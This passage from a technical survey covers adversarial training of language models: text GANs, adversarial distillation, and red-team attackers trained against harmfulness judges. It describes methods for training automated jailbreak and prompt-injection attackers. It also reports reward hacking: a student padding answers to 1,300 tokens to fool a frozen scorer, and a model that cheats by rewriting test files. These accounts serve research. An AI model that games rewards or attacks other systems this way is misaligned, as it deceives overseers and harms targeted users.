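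GANs had done better on tests that measured only quality because adversarial training reduces variety. In Caccia and colleagues' runs, the generator's entropy, a measure of how varied its choices are, dropped sharply as soon as adversarial training began. This effect, similar to lowering the temperature, could explain much of the GANs' apparent improvement over likelihood-trained models, which were sampled at temperature 1.

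Maximum likelihood heavily penalises a model for giving a real sentence a probability near zero, since the logarithm falls without limit. A GAN generator isn't directly penalised for a sentence it never writes, just as the generator on the ring could keep missing a cluster. Sampling from a likelihood-trained model at a low temperature can trade variety for quality after training, but a collapsed generator can't recover missing sentences. Raising the temperature during GAN training didn't solve this. In 30 runs, generators adapted to the higher temperature and produced less varied text in use.

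Other evaluations reached the same conclusion. *Evaluating Text GANs as Language Models* (2018) estimated the probabilities that character-level GANs assign to real text and found that the GANs did far worse than leading language models. *On Accurate Evaluation of GANs for Language Generation* (2018) found that text GANs did best with the smallest learning rate after pretraining, meaning that GAN training barely changed the pretrained model.

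### ScratchGAN: removing the pretraining

If text GANs worked best when they stayed close to their likelihood-trained starting point, it was unclear whether adversarial training could teach language at all. *Training Language GANs from Scratch* (de Masson d'Autume, Rosca and colleagues, 2019) removed likelihood pretraining. Its model, ScratchGAN, addresses the noise and the missing rewards separately.

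To supply rewards early in training, its discriminator is a recurrent network that scores a sentence after every word:

$$r_t = 2D(\hat y_t\mid \hat y_{1:t-1}) - 1, \qquad R_t = \sum_{s=t}^{T}\gamma^{\,s-t}r_s$$

If a sentence goes wrong at the eighth word, the first seven can still earn high rewards. The discount $\gamma$ reduces the influence of rewards for later words. Its best value on news was 0.23, so a reward two words later counted about 5% as much as an immediate one. Training therefore depended mostly on whether each word fit the words before it, as in likelihood training, except that a discriminator judged the fit and the generator had written the preceding words.

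ScratchGAN reduces noise by using batches of 512 or 768 sentences and subtracting a moving average of past rewards from each new reward. To keep the discriminator from memorising real sentences, it regularises it with layer normalisation, random removal of parts of the input, and a penalty on large weights. When de Masson d'Autume and colleagues added these features one at a time, larger batches helped most, and discriminator regularisation also helped substantially.

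The main measure of ScratchGAN's performance was the Fréchet embedding distance, a text version of the image measure FID, where lower is better. On news, ScratchGAN scored 0.015, compared with 0.084 for a SeqGAN-like model without pretraining. On WikiText-103, a set of almost 4 million sentences from Wikipedia, ScratchGAN scored slightly better than a likelihood-trained model. Across 50 runs on news with different random seeds, it averaged 0.018 with a standard deviation of 0.0008, and no run diverged or collapsed.

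On perplexity, however, ScratchGAN did much worse than the likelihood-trained model. Its perplexity on news text was 154, meaning it was as uncertain about the real next word as if it were choosing among 154 equally likely words. The likelihood-trained model's perplexity was 42. This test favours the likelihood-trained model, which was trained to minimise perplexity, but the gap is large. The likelihood-trained model also had more variety on the two language-model measures. ScratchGAN therefore showed that adversarial training could reliably learn language from random weights, but not that it was better overall than likelihood training.

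In its experiments, training against past versions of the opponent gave no improvement over training a single pair, and taking five discriminator steps per generator step didn't work. But in the best settings for news text, the discriminator's learning rate was about 98 times the generator's. Training can therefore be stable with a much faster discriminator when the discriminator is regularised and gives a reward for each word. The Dirac-GAN behaves similarly with a gradient penalty.

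### ColdGANs: sampling closer to the likely text

In *ColdGANs*, Scialom, Dray and colleagues (2020) looked for the problem in the samples that a text GAN trains on. A generator sampling at temperature 1 will probably pick a very unlikely word within the first few steps, so the discriminator can learn to recognise those odd words and little else.

To test this, they trained discriminators on summaries from the same generator at different temperatures. The table shows the average probability that each discriminator gave to a text being human-written.

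| Discriminator trained on | Human summaries | Samples at temperature 0 | Samples at temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 0 | 0.79 | 0.17 | 0.84 |
| Temperature 1 | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.23 |
| Temperatures 0, 1 and infinity | 0.69 | 0.24 | 0.24 |

The discriminator trained on samples drawn at temperature 1 can barely distinguish the generator's most likely summaries from human ones. The reward is therefore least reliable on the summaries a user would normally see. Training on samples from several temperatures fixes this, but makes the discriminator worse at recognising human text.

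ColdGANs instead sample at a low temperature and use those samples to train both networks. Samples from a different distribution would normally bias the generator's gradient, so each one gets an importance weight, the ratio of its probability at temperature 1, $\pi_\theta$, to its probability under the cautious sampling, $\hat\pi_\theta$:

$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}_{Y\sim\hat\pi_\theta}\left[\frac{\pi_\theta(Y)}{\hat\pi_\theta(Y)}\,D(Y)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(Y)\right]$$

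In the earlier example, halving the temperature changed probabilities of 0.6 and 0.1 to 0.78 and 0.02, so the likely word gets a weight of about 0.8 and the unlikely one about 4.6. In principle the weights exactly cancel the change in sampling, but in a finite run, sentences made of many unlikely words would get very large weights and almost never appear, so the generator learns mainly from plausible text. The best variant mostly uses nucleus sampling, which draws only from the most likely words that together make up most of the probability.

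Scialom and colleagues started both the generator and the discriminator from T5-small, a pretrained language model with 60 million parameters, and first trained them by maximum likelihood. They tested the networks on writing questions about a passage and summarising news. ROUGE-L, the usual measure for summaries, compares a summary's word order with that of a reference summary.

| Training of T5-small | Questions, BLEU-4 | Summaries, ROUGE-L |
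|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | 19.65 | 40.37 |
| GAN, temperature 1 | 18.84 | 36.42 |
| ColdGAN, temperature 0.2 | 20.23 | 40.74 |
| ColdGAN, temperature 0.2 and nucleus | 20.55 | 40.61 |

Ordinary GAN training made the pretrained model worse, but ColdGAN's cautious sampling made it slightly better. The gains were even smaller with BART, a larger pretrained model, whose scores rose from 22.68 to 23.05 on questions and from 40.90 to 41.12 on summaries. Three human judges rated BART's questions as more fluent after ColdGAN training (4.36 out of 5, up from 3.80) but slightly less answerable (4.01, down from 4.11).

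The ColdGAN paper also reports that two of its variants beat likelihood training across a whole temperature sweep on news sentences. This result contradicts the pattern Caccia and colleagues found, but it relies on BLEU and Self-BLEU. De Masson d'Autume and colleagues had found that a simple model predicting each word from the previous four scored almost the same as real news on those measures, although its sentences were very poor. The results on questions and summaries are more convincing evidence that adversarial training can help, but those tasks call for one good answer and don't test variety.

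Scialom and colleagues also tried a remedy for cycling. Their discriminators were less accurate on samples from an earlier version of the generator, so they filled 1% of each discriminator's training set with old samples. Removing these samples lowered the question score only from 20.55 to 20.52 and the summary score from 40.61 to 40.44. In these runs, changing how the generator explored had a much larger effect than including old samples.

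### Is a discriminator necessary?

De Masson d'Autume and colleagues recall an earlier result that connects policy gradient with maximum likelihood. If the reward for a text is $p_{\text{data}}(Y)/G_\theta(Y)$, the policy gradient becomes the likelihood gradient:

$$\mathbb{E}_{Y\sim G_\theta}\left[\frac{p_{\text{data}}(Y)}{G_\theta(Y)}\nabla\log G_\theta(Y)\right] = \mathbb{E}_{Y\sim p_{\text{data}}}\big[\nabla\log G_\theta(Y)\big]$$

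An optimal GAN discriminator supplies exactly this reward, because $D^*/(1-D^*) = p_{\text{data}}/G_\theta$. If the data are half cats and half dogs but the generator produces 90% cats, each dog earns a reward of 5 and each cat 0.56. Likelihood training provides the same push toward dogs directly from the data, without waiting for the generator to produce a dog.

Alvarez-Melis, Garg and Kalai (2022), in *Why GANs are overkill for NLP*, turned this connection into a general argument. They measure how well a discriminator $f$, which outputs a number from 0 to 1, separates a model $q$ from the data $p$ by its advantage:

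$$a(f) = \mathbb{E}_q[f(x)] - \mathbb{E}_p[f(x)]$$

The advantage is 1 for a perfect discriminator of generated text and 0 for a useless one. They start with log-linear models, in which the probability of a text is proportional to $\exp(\sum_i\theta_i f_i(x))$ for some fixed features $f_i$, such as word counts. For these models,

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial\theta_i}\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q_\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{q_\theta}[f_i(x)] - \mathbb{E}_p[f_i(x)] = a(f_i)$$

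Maximum likelihood minimises the KL divergence on the left. The slope of this divergence is zero exactly when no feature can distinguish the model from the data. A GAN that used the same features as discriminators would therefore reach the maximum-likelihood solution if it converged.

With other models, any discriminator can show how to improve the likelihood. If its advantage is at least $a$, one can make the texts it flags less likely:

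$$q'(x) = \frac{q(x)\,e^{-a f(x)}}{\sum_{x'}q(x')\,e^{-a f(x')}}$$

Alvarez-Melis and colleagues prove that this update lowers the log-loss, the average negative log-probability of the training texts, by at least $a^2/2$, where $a$ is the discriminator's advantage. In the cat-and-dog example, a discriminator that flags every cat has an advantage of 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4, which guarantees a drop of at least 0.08. The update lowers the share of cats from 90% to 86% and the log-loss from 1.20 to 1.05, a drop of 0.15. Repeating the update with a new discriminator each time leads to an even split, the same result as counting the animals in the data.

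Conversely, if a second model has a lower log-loss than the first, comparing the probabilities the two models assign to a text gives a discriminator that can distinguish the first model's output from the data.

For whole sentences, the sum in the denominator covers too many texts to compute. Alvarez-Melis and colleagues therefore use discriminators that compare a real next word with a generated one after the same real beginning, so the sum covers only the vocabulary. By their theorem, if training starts with a model that gives 5,700 words equal probability, the discriminators' average advantage falls below 0.1 within about 1,730 rounds.

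### Where the argument stops applying

In the proof, the improved model combines the old one with the discriminator, so it can be larger than the original. If the model can't grow, maximizing likelihood and fooling a discriminator may conflict. Alvarez-Melis and colleagues give the example of modeling human ages with a uniform distribution from 0 to some maximum. Maximum likelihood must set the maximum at 119, the age of the oldest living person at the time, to give that person a nonzero probability. But this puts about 17% of people at 100 or older, which a discriminator could easily detect. A maximum below 100 looks more realistic but has infinite log-loss, because it gives anyone older zero probability.

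Language models of a fixed size can face a milder version of this conflict. Scialom and colleagues cite discriminators that recognise long machine-written articles and summaries about 97% of the time. If Alvarez-Melis and colleagues are right, this accuracy means that a larger model could achieve a lower log-loss, and they recommend training one. Their argument doesn't prove that likelihood training makes text as hard to recognise as it can be at the original size.

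A discriminator that judges one word at a time can also miss errors that add up over a text. Suppose a model puts 1% of its probability at each step on words that never fit there. The discriminator gains an advantage of only 0.01, but 63% of the model's 100-word texts contain at least one such word. The theorem also covers only the model's predictions after prefixes of real text, so it doesn't address exposure bias.

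The evidence on exposure bias is mixed. Caccia and colleagues expected it to hurt likelihood training most on long texts, but found that the difficulties of GAN training hurt more. Scialom and colleagues found that ColdGANs' relative gain over maximum likelihood grew with the length of the question. Scialom and colleagues' discriminators also recognised machine text well even when the generator saw only real beginnings, so exposure bias can't be the only reason machine text is recognisable.

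The case for maximum likelihood also assumes that the goal is to match the data and that the model's probabilities are easy to compute. An image GAN's generator produces a picture without giving its probability, so maximum likelihood isn't directly available. A language model gives probabilities, but an attacker has no dataset of the attacks that will work against the defender's next version. Likelihood training can teach an attacker to imitate known attacks, but finding new ones requires a score from a judge. Attacker training therefore still has the noise and missing rewards of policy gradients, without the simpler alternative that made GANs unnecessary for ordinary text generation.

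## Generative adversarial distillation: a learned discriminator as the reward for a language model

Distillation trains a small language model, the student, to answer like a larger one, the teacher. When the teacher is a commercial model, the student's developers usually see only its text and not its word probabilities. The standard method is then sequence-level knowledge distillation (SeqKD), which trains the student by maximum likelihood on the teacher's answers. *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Ye, Dong and colleagues, 2025) instead uses generative adversarial distillation (GAD), a GAN in which the student is the generator and a discriminator learns to tell the student's answers from the teacher's. GAD mostly outperformed SeqKD.

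### How the discriminator becomes a reward

For a prompt $x$ with teacher answer $y_t$, the student writes an answer $G(x)$, and the discriminator $D$ gives each answer a score. The value function is

$$\max_G \min_D\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y_t)}\Big[-\log\sigma\big(D(y_t)-D(G(x))\big)\Big], \qquad \sigma(u)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}$$

Here $\sigma$ turns the difference in scores into a probability that the first answer is the teacher's. If the teacher's answer scores 2 points higher, the probability is 0.88 and the discriminator's loss is 0.13. If the scores are equal, the loss is 0.69. This loss is R3GAN's paired loss with the sign of the scores reversed, except that both answers in a pair are to the same prompt.

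The discriminator starts as a copy of the student with an extra layer that outputs one number per answer. The student learns by policy gradient, with the discriminator's score, $D(G(x))$, as the reward. It writes eight answers to each prompt, and each answer's reward is measured relative to those of the other seven, as in Tava's attacker training. The discriminator then trains on the same eight answers, each paired with the teacher's answer. The same answer can therefore earn a high reward early in training and a low one later.

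Before this game starts, both networks train for one pass through the data. The student trains by maximum likelihood on the teacher's answers, while the discriminator learns to rank those answers above the student's. The two networks then train adversarially for two more passes.

### Scores against maximum likelihood

Ye and colleagues took about 200,000 prompts from real chatbot conversations (the LMSYS collection) and collected GPT-5-Chat's answers to them. For evaluation, GPT-4o wrote its own answer to each test prompt and graded the student's answer against it, so a score of 50 means the student did as well as GPT-4o. The table gives scores on LMSYS prompts and the average over three other prompt collections.

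| Student | LMSYS: untrained | SeqKD | GAD | Others: untrained | SeqKD | GAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion parameters | 45.8 | 47.5 | 48.9 | 46.0 | 46.2 | 47.9 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 48.7 | 49.2 | 50.8 | 48.3 | 48.3 | 50.0 |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 50.0 | 50.6 | 52.1 | 49.5 | 49.1 | 51.0 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 44.0 | 47.6 | 48.1 | 46.6 | 47.4 | 48.8 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 46.9 | 49.7 | 50.3 | 47.6 | 48.4 | 49.5 |

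The teacher scored 51.7 on LMSYS, slightly below the largest GAD student, probably more because of the grading than because the student is better. The student's answers averaged 439 tokens, compared with 329 for the teacher and 319 for SeqKD, so a grader biased towards long answers would favour the student. Human annotators also preferred GAD in more than half of cases in almost every comparison, though they may favour long answers too.

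As with the text GANs that Caccia and colleagues tested, GAD's lead could partly reflect less varied output, which a lower sampling temperature would also produce. Ye and colleagues sampled only at temperature 0.8. In *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues (2026) later retrained two of the students and removed sampling noise by always taking the most likely next word. GAD's average score was still higher than SeqKD's under all three graders, by 0.5, 0.1 and 1.9 points for the Qwen student and by 1.1 to 2.4 points for the Llama student.

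None of these tests measures variety. In a toy experiment by Ye and colleagues, the teacher's distribution had several peaks and the student's could have only one. The likelihood-trained student spread its probability over all the peaks, while the GAD student concentrated on the part it could match. Ye and colleagues consider this an advantage, and it may be one for answering questions, but an attacker that did the same would miss most of the defender's weaknesses.

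The balance between the networks still matters. Removing the discriminator's warm-up lowered the 7B student's LMSYS score from 50.8 to 49.0, just below SeqKD, and removing the student's warm-up instead lowered it to 49.7. Giving the 3B student a 7B discriminator lowered its score from 48.9 to 47.8, much as a larger vision network had hurt the one-step image model in *ROAD*.

### Frozen or updated

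Ye and colleagues also tested what happens when the discriminator stops learning. They trained a student for one pass by SeqKD, froze it, and trained a discriminator on its answers for two passes. They then froze the discriminator and used it as the student's reward. After about 300 steps, the student was exploiting the reward by writing answers of up to 1,300 tokens that looked nothing like the teacher's. When the discriminator kept updating, training stayed stable for thousands of steps.

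The frozen discriminator was trained on many of the student's answers, so too little training is an unlikely explanation. But those answers all came from a single version of the student, and training on them did not prepare the discriminator to score a 1,300-token answer. An updated discriminator is trained on such answers as soon as they appear and learns to score them below the teacher's. The evidence for this explanation is thin, because Ye and colleagues give no benchmark scores for the frozen version and did not try a stronger KL penalty.

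A short calculation suggests that the penalty matters. Ma and colleagues prove that the best possible score is

$$r^*(x,y) = \log\frac{\tau(y\mid x)}{q(y\mid x)} + c(x)$$

where $\tau$ is the teacher's distribution, $q$ is the distribution of the student answers used to train the discriminator, and $c(x)$ is the same for every answer to a prompt. (The optimal discriminator of the 2014 GAN contains the same ratio.) Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025), in *Escaping the Verifier*, give the best policy for a fixed reward $r$ and a KL penalty of weight $\beta$:

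$$\pi^*(y\mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

If the frozen discriminator is perfect and the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the student it trained on, then $\pi^*$ is proportional to $q\,(\tau/q)^{1/\beta}$. At $\beta=1$ this is the teacher's distribution, so a frozen discriminator would be enough. In the cat-and-dog example, a student that starts at 90% cats ends at an even split when $\beta=1$ and at 90% dogs when $\beta=0.5$. As $\beta$ approaches zero, it produces only dogs. GAD uses $\beta=0.001$. This value isn't directly comparable to those in the example, because GAD rescales the rewards within each group, but a penalty this weak would do little to stop the student from over-optimizing a frozen reward. Updating the discriminator removes the problem without a stronger penalty, by lowering the score of dogs once they become too common.

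*Right in the Right Way* reports a related result for a model that solves arithmetic puzzles and can cheat by rewriting the test file. When passing the test was the only reward, the model cheated in more than 96% of cases at each of three KL settings, the strongest of which was 0.01. The paper's own method multiplies the test result by a discriminator's estimate of the probability that the answer came from a set of demonstrations. With this method, cheating rose around step 30, then fell back to about 1%, presumably because the discriminator had learned to recognise it. The paper did not test a frozen discriminator, so the experiment can't separate the effect of updating the discriminator from the effect of having one. *Beyond SFT-to-RL* (2026), which aligns models that handle images and text, also updates its discriminators alongside the policy to keep the reward from becoming outdated.

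### A critic that can declare a tie

Cai and colleagues replace the score with a written judgement. Their method, RARO, requires expert answers to a set of questions but does not require a program that can check answers. A critic receives a question with two answers, one from an expert and one from the model, without being told which is which. It writes out its reasoning, then either picks one as the expert's or declares a tie. The same language model serves as both answerer and critic, and it is trained in both roles by policy gradient.

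In the arithmetic and mathematics experiments, the critic receives a reward of 1 for identifying the expert's answer, 0.55 for declaring a tie and 0 for a mistake, so it should declare a tie whenever it is less than 55% sure. The policy, meaning the model in its answering role, receives 1 if the critic mistakes its answer for the expert's, 0.6 for a tie and 0 otherwise. The two rewards add up to 1.15 for a tie and 1 for any other verdict, so the game is not zero-sum. Without the tie option, the critic would have to guess between two equally good answers, and the policy would be learning from random rewards. After about 150 steps, about 70% of verdicts were ties.

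The table compares RARO with other ways of using the same expert answers, and with reinforcement learning where the reward comes from a program that has access to the correct answer. The poetry column shows how often GPT-5 chose the model's poem over the human original. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model to favour one answer over another without a separate reward model.

| Training | Number puzzles, 1.5 billion parameters (%) | Mathematics, 7 billion (%) | Poetry, 7 billion (%) |
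|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 | 44.2 | 1.2 |
| Maximum likelihood | 40.7 | 42.3 | 5.9 |
| DPO, best of three rounds | 40.4 | 36.9 | 5.1 |
| RARO | 54.4 | 57.5 | 25.0 |
| Reward from a checking program | 57.7 | 66.2 | – |

RARO also learned from experts' final answers without their reasoning. It takes 15% to 32% longer per step than training with a checking program and needs more steps, because the critic must first learn to judge answers. But the critic remains useful after training, and using it to pick the best of 16 answers raised the 1.5-billion-parameter model's mathematics accuracy from 41.6% to 53.6%.

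### Remembering old answers

RARO depends heavily on a replay buffer, which stores all past answers and supplies half of the critic's comparisons. On mathematics with the 1.5-billion model, removing the buffer lowered accuracy from 41.3% to 35.4%, about the same as maximum likelihood. Without the buffer, the critic's reward began to swing widely after about 300 steps, until the critic labeled every comparison a tie and learning stopped. Cai and colleagues attribute this to the policy rotating through a few tricks and returning to each one after the critic had forgotten it. The cycling they describe is the same as that seen on the ring of Gaussians. Even with the buffer, both rewards oscillated during poetry training.

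Ma and colleagues made a similar change to GAD. They filled half of each discriminator batch with comparisons from roughly the previous 16 steps, while the student still trained only on fresh answers. Average scores rose by 1.0 to 2.0 points over plain GAD, and all 24 combinations of student, grader and test set improved. In one run, the discriminator's accuracy on fresh pairs fell below chance once instead of six times. Below-chance accuracy means the discriminator is rating the student's newest answers above the teacher's, so the student has changed faster than the discriminator.

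Old samples had made little difference in ColdGANs, but they made up only 1% of the discriminator's training set there. *Right in the Right Way* also uses a half share of old samples, drawn at random from the whole run, and fills the other half with recent samples. It updates the discriminator only when its accuracy falls below 80%. Even so, the paper reports reducing the instability but not eliminating it. All three methods train the current discriminator on old outputs, as Ge and colleagues did. Metz and colleagues had instead tried training the generator against old discriminators, which failed.

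### Doing without a separate discriminator

An earlier method, SPIN, from *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models* (2024), sets a model against its own previous version. As *NeMo-Aligner* (2024) describes the loop, the previous version answers every prompt in a set of human-written examples, and the new version learns to prefer the human answers. It then becomes the previous version for the next round. The loss is the one used in DPO:

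$$-\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{q_\theta(y^+)}{q_{\text{ref}}(y^+)} - \beta\log\frac{q_\theta(y^-)}{q_{\text{ref}}(y^-)}\right)$$

This is GAD's discriminator loss with the score $D(y)$ replaced by how much the model $q_\theta$ has raised an answer's probability relative to a fixed reference $q_{\text{ref}}$. The preferred answer is $y^+$ and the rejected one is $y^-$. One network acts as both generator and discriminator, so there is no policy gradient. The SPIN paper proves that training converges only when the model matches the human data, so that data also limits how good the model can get.

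Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SODA*, go further by never updating the rejected answers. They collect these once from the untrained student, pair them with GPT-5-Chat's answers, and run DPO on the pairs. On four student models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, SODA matched or beat the best competing method in 15 of 16 settings, trained ten times as fast as GAD and used 27% less peak memory.

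This is consistent with the frozen-discriminator experiment because a DPO student trains on a fixed list of answers and never searches for whatever scores highest, so it has little chance to discover that 1,300 tokens of padding fool the scorer. Updating the scorer during training is most useful when the model searches for high-scoring answers, as an attacker must. SODA's comparison also covers only chat answers. In Cai and colleagues' mathematics experiment, DPO made the 7-billion-parameter model worse than it was before training, even with fresh answers in each round.

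### What has changed since SeqGAN

SeqGAN's discriminator could easily identify a weak generator's text and gave almost all of it the same low reward. A pretrained student already writes fluent answers, so the discriminator has to judge their content. Prompts also help, because eight answers to one prompt provide a baseline for that prompt, and the teacher's answer is an example of a good response. A discriminator built from a language model can also follow a whole argument, and in RARO it can reason before it decides. When Cai and colleagues removed that reasoning, the critic output a tie every time.

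One score still has to cover an answer of up to 1,536 tokens, and the discriminator can still learn shortcuts. When *Right in the Right Way* gave its discriminator complete stories, it judged them largely by length, and the length of the model's stories swung up and down. Summarising each story first made training steadier.

A milder form of the missing-reward problem also occurs. In *Revisiting On-policy Adversarial Black-Box Distillation*, Cui, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out that GAD's discriminator learns to separate teacher from student, whereas the student learns from differences among its own answers. Suppose the teacher's answer scores 2. If two student answers score 1 and −1, the average loss is 0.18, but if both score 0, it is 0.13. The loss therefore favours giving the student's answers similar scores. In about 8.5% of groups, the spread of scores was less than 15% of the overall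 spread, and dividing by such a small spread magnifies noise. Doubling the number of answers per prompt barely helped. Penalising groups with little spread and then stretching the larger differences raised the 3-billion Qwen student's LMSYS score from 48.4 to 50.2. In the same study, plain GAD scored below SeqKD on LMSYS with a 1-billion Llama student, 42.6 against 43.0.

GAD and RARO both rely on a reference answer for every prompt, which a judge scoring harm lacks. The references let the discriminator penalize any habit that the student overuses. They also give training an end point, because the reward can no longer distinguish the student's answers from the references once the two match.

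## Red-team attackers scored by a fixed harmfulness judge

In the simplest form of attacker training, only the attacker learns, and a fixed judge scores its attempts. Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) used this arrangement in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* to find questions that made a chatbot give offensive replies. Red teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses before someone else does.

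### A frozen chatbot and a fixed classifier

The attacker and the chatbot were both built from Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters. The judge was a smaller Gopher that Perez and colleagues had trained on conversations in which paid testers tried to provoke chatbots. If the judge gave a reply probability $r$ of being offensive, the attacker's reward was

$$-\log(1-r)$$

The 2014 GAN generator has the same objective, with the discriminator's probability in place of $r$. But in this experiment neither the chatbot nor the judge learned from the attacks. A KL penalty with weight $\alpha$ kept the attacker close to its starting point, and the reward had weight $1-\alpha$.

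Before any training, the attacker wrote half a million different questions, and 3.7% of them (18,444) drew an offensive reply. With reinforcement learning and the weakest penalty ($\alpha=0.3$), the success rate rose above 40%, but 78% of the questions contained the word "invisible", because the chatbot often answered offensively when asked what it would do if it were invisible. A slightly stronger penalty ($\alpha=0.4$) produced questions about as successful and as varied as those of the human testers. The untrained attacker drew its 18,444 offensive replies with much more varied questions, so the attacker with the highest success rate doesn't necessarily expose the most weaknesses.

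### Why the attacker narrows without an opponent

With a fixed reward and a KL penalty of weight $\beta$, the best policy gives each attack a probability proportional to its starting probability times $\exp(\text{reward}/\beta)$, as in the distillation example. The earlier attacker's fiction framings succeed 60% of the time and its translations 50%. If it starts by using both equally often, the best policy uses fiction for 52% of attacks at $\beta=1$, 73% at $\beta=0.1$ and 99% at $\beta=0.02$. A weak penalty lets the attacker move away from ineffective prompts, but it also makes the attacker use a slightly better attack almost every time.

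The logarithm in Perez and colleagues' reward strengthens this effect. At $\beta=0.5$, a prompt gets 2,500 times as large a boost when the judge rates its reply 99% likely to be offensive as when the judge rates it 50% likely.

Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024) add in *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models* that neither the reward nor the KL penalty encourages the attacker to try anything new. Once the attacker finds a few successful prompts, training reinforces them, and the attacker samples other prompts less often. It can therefore come to favour one of two equally good attacks by chance, and a weak KL penalty does little to restore the balance.

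In *Evolving Diverse Red-team Language Models in Multi-round Multi-agent Games*, Ma, Yang and colleagues (2023) trained an attacker against a fixed target in this way. Questions about stealing made up 54.7% of the attacker's output, and questions about killing made up another 23.1%. Liu and colleagues also saw attacks converge on a few themes when only the attacker was learning.

Tava's experiment lacked a comparison with a frozen defender, but Tan and colleagues provide one for their system, TriPlay-RL. They trained the attacker with and without updates to the defender and judge, and with and without a penalty for attacks that resembled earlier successful ones. The table gives the diversity of 1,000 attacks and the success rate against two models outside the training loop.

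| Defender and judge | Similarity penalty | Diversity | Success against Nemotron Nano 8B (%) | Success against Llama 3.1 8B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Updated | yes | 0.588 | 85.4 | 6.6 |
| Updated | no | 0.514 | 90.9 | 6.0 |
| Frozen | yes | 0.156 | 95.1 | 2.8 |
| Frozen | no | 0.004 | 98.2 | 0.2 |

With everything else frozen and no penalty, the attacker repeated fixed templates that beat the weaker model almost every time but rarely worked on the stronger one. (The paper's text gives 2.8% instead of 0.2% for the last figure, which would still be well below 6%.) Updating the defender and judge preserved far more variety than the penalty did. Tava's attackers narrowed even though their defender was learning, which fits the suspicion that it learned too slowly. But Tan and colleagues always froze or updated the defender and judge together, so we can't tell from their experiment which of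 the two preserved the variety.

### Paying for novelty

Researchers first tried to fix the collapse by changing the reward. Hong and colleagues trained a small attacker, GPT-2 with 137 million parameters, to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[R(y) - \beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) - \lambda_E\log\pi(x\mid z) + \sum_i\lambda_i B_i(x)\Big]$$

Here $R(y)$ is the judge's score for the target's reply $y$, and $z$ is the text that prompts the attacker to write the attack $x$. The third term rewards randomness. The novelty terms $B_i$ fall when an attack resembles any earlier attack from the same run. One measures similarity in wording, and the other measures similarity in meaning.

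Adding a novelty reward leaves the judge fixed but lowers an attack's score each time the attacker repeats it. This resembles the discriminator in fictitious play, which compares real data with everything the generator has produced so far. The real data let that discriminator raise the score of whatever the generator is missing, whereas a novelty reward can only lower the score of what the attacker has already written.

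Against a plain text-continuation model, the curious attacker drew about as many toxic replies as an attacker trained with ordinary reinforcement learning, and its prompts were more varied. Against two models trained to follow instructions, it drew more toxic replies and its prompts were again more varied. Simpler remedies didn't match it. A stronger KL penalty gave more variety but fewer toxic replies, a higher sampling temperature added too little variety, and rewarding randomness alone left the variety of wording unchanged.

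Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, put the variety into the task itself. A language model first wrote thousands of different goals, each with its own yes-or-no test of success. The attacker then made several attempts at each goal. From the second attempt on, part of its reward was

$$R_{\text{div}} = 1 - \max_{t<T}\ \mathrm{sim}\big(\phi_{\text{style}}(p_t),\ \phi_{\text{style}}(p_T)\big)$$

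where $p_T$ is the latest attack, $p_t$ is an earlier one, and $\phi_{\text{style}}$ is a text embedding with the part that represents the goal removed. An attacker therefore earns nothing for simply changing the subject and has to change its tactics.

The table gives Beutel and colleagues' results for attacks on GPT-4 Turbo, a leading model at the time. The researchers used a general-purpose moderation classifier to determine which attacks had succeeded.

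| Attacker | Diversity | Diversity of style | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted with one example, no training | 0.24 | 0.67 | 0.01 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.96 |
| Curiosity reward | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.69 |
| Separate goals, one attempt | 0.11 | 0.31 | 0.89 |
| Separate goals, several attempts | 0.15 | 0.38 | 0.86 |
| The same, rewarded for style | 0.14 | 0.48 | 0.79 |

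The new methods recovered a good part of the lost variety, with a modest drop in success rate. Results varied considerably between runs, most of all for the curiosity reward, whose success rate had a spread of 0.42 across three runs.

An attacker can also exploit a measure of variety. Beutel and colleagues found that adding arbitrary text was an easy way to make attacks count as different, so they penalised length. The curiosity-trained attacks looked fairly uniform to human readers even when their measured diversity seemed high.

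The attacks also mostly failed to meet their assigned goals. The success reward was the average of the moderation score and the goal's own test, so an attack could get half the reward from the moderation score alone. The attackers passed the goals' own tests only 15% of the time with one attempt and 3% with several.

The same paper tested prompt injection, which hides instructions in a web page or tool output that the model is only supposed to read. No general-purpose classifier was available, so a goal-specific test was the only measure of success. Training raised the success rate from 2% to between 32% and 42%. A goal-specific test can therefore guide an attacker when the reward includes no easier measure of success.

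### When a high score is the judge's mistake

When the judge counts an attack as successful, the attack may have exposed a weakness in the target or in the judge. Hong and colleagues report 196 prompts that drew toxic replies from a Llama 2 chat model with an official score of 0% on a toxicity test. But all four examples in the paper's main text are polite and harmless. In one, which the judge, a classifier, rated 94% likely to be toxic, the chatbot explains that a language model can't become a doctor. So at least some of the 196 look like classifier errors.

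A judge's rare errors matter more when an attacker makes many attempts. If a judge wrongly flags one in 1,000 harmless replies as harmful, the chance of at least one such error is 1.6% in 16 attempts, 63% in 1,000 and almost 100% in 10,000. Reinforcement learning then makes these errors more frequent, because it rewards the attacker for whatever triggered them.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) measured such errors. Its researchers ran five kinds of attack on four open models and used one automatic judge to pick out replies that looked harmful. People then labelled 6,642 of these replies. They counted a reply as harmful if it complied with the request, even if its instructions wouldn't have worked. By the paper's counts, only 1,437 were harmful, or 22%. (The text attaches the percentages the other way round, but it also reports that the most harmless rating was the most common, which fits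 the counts.)

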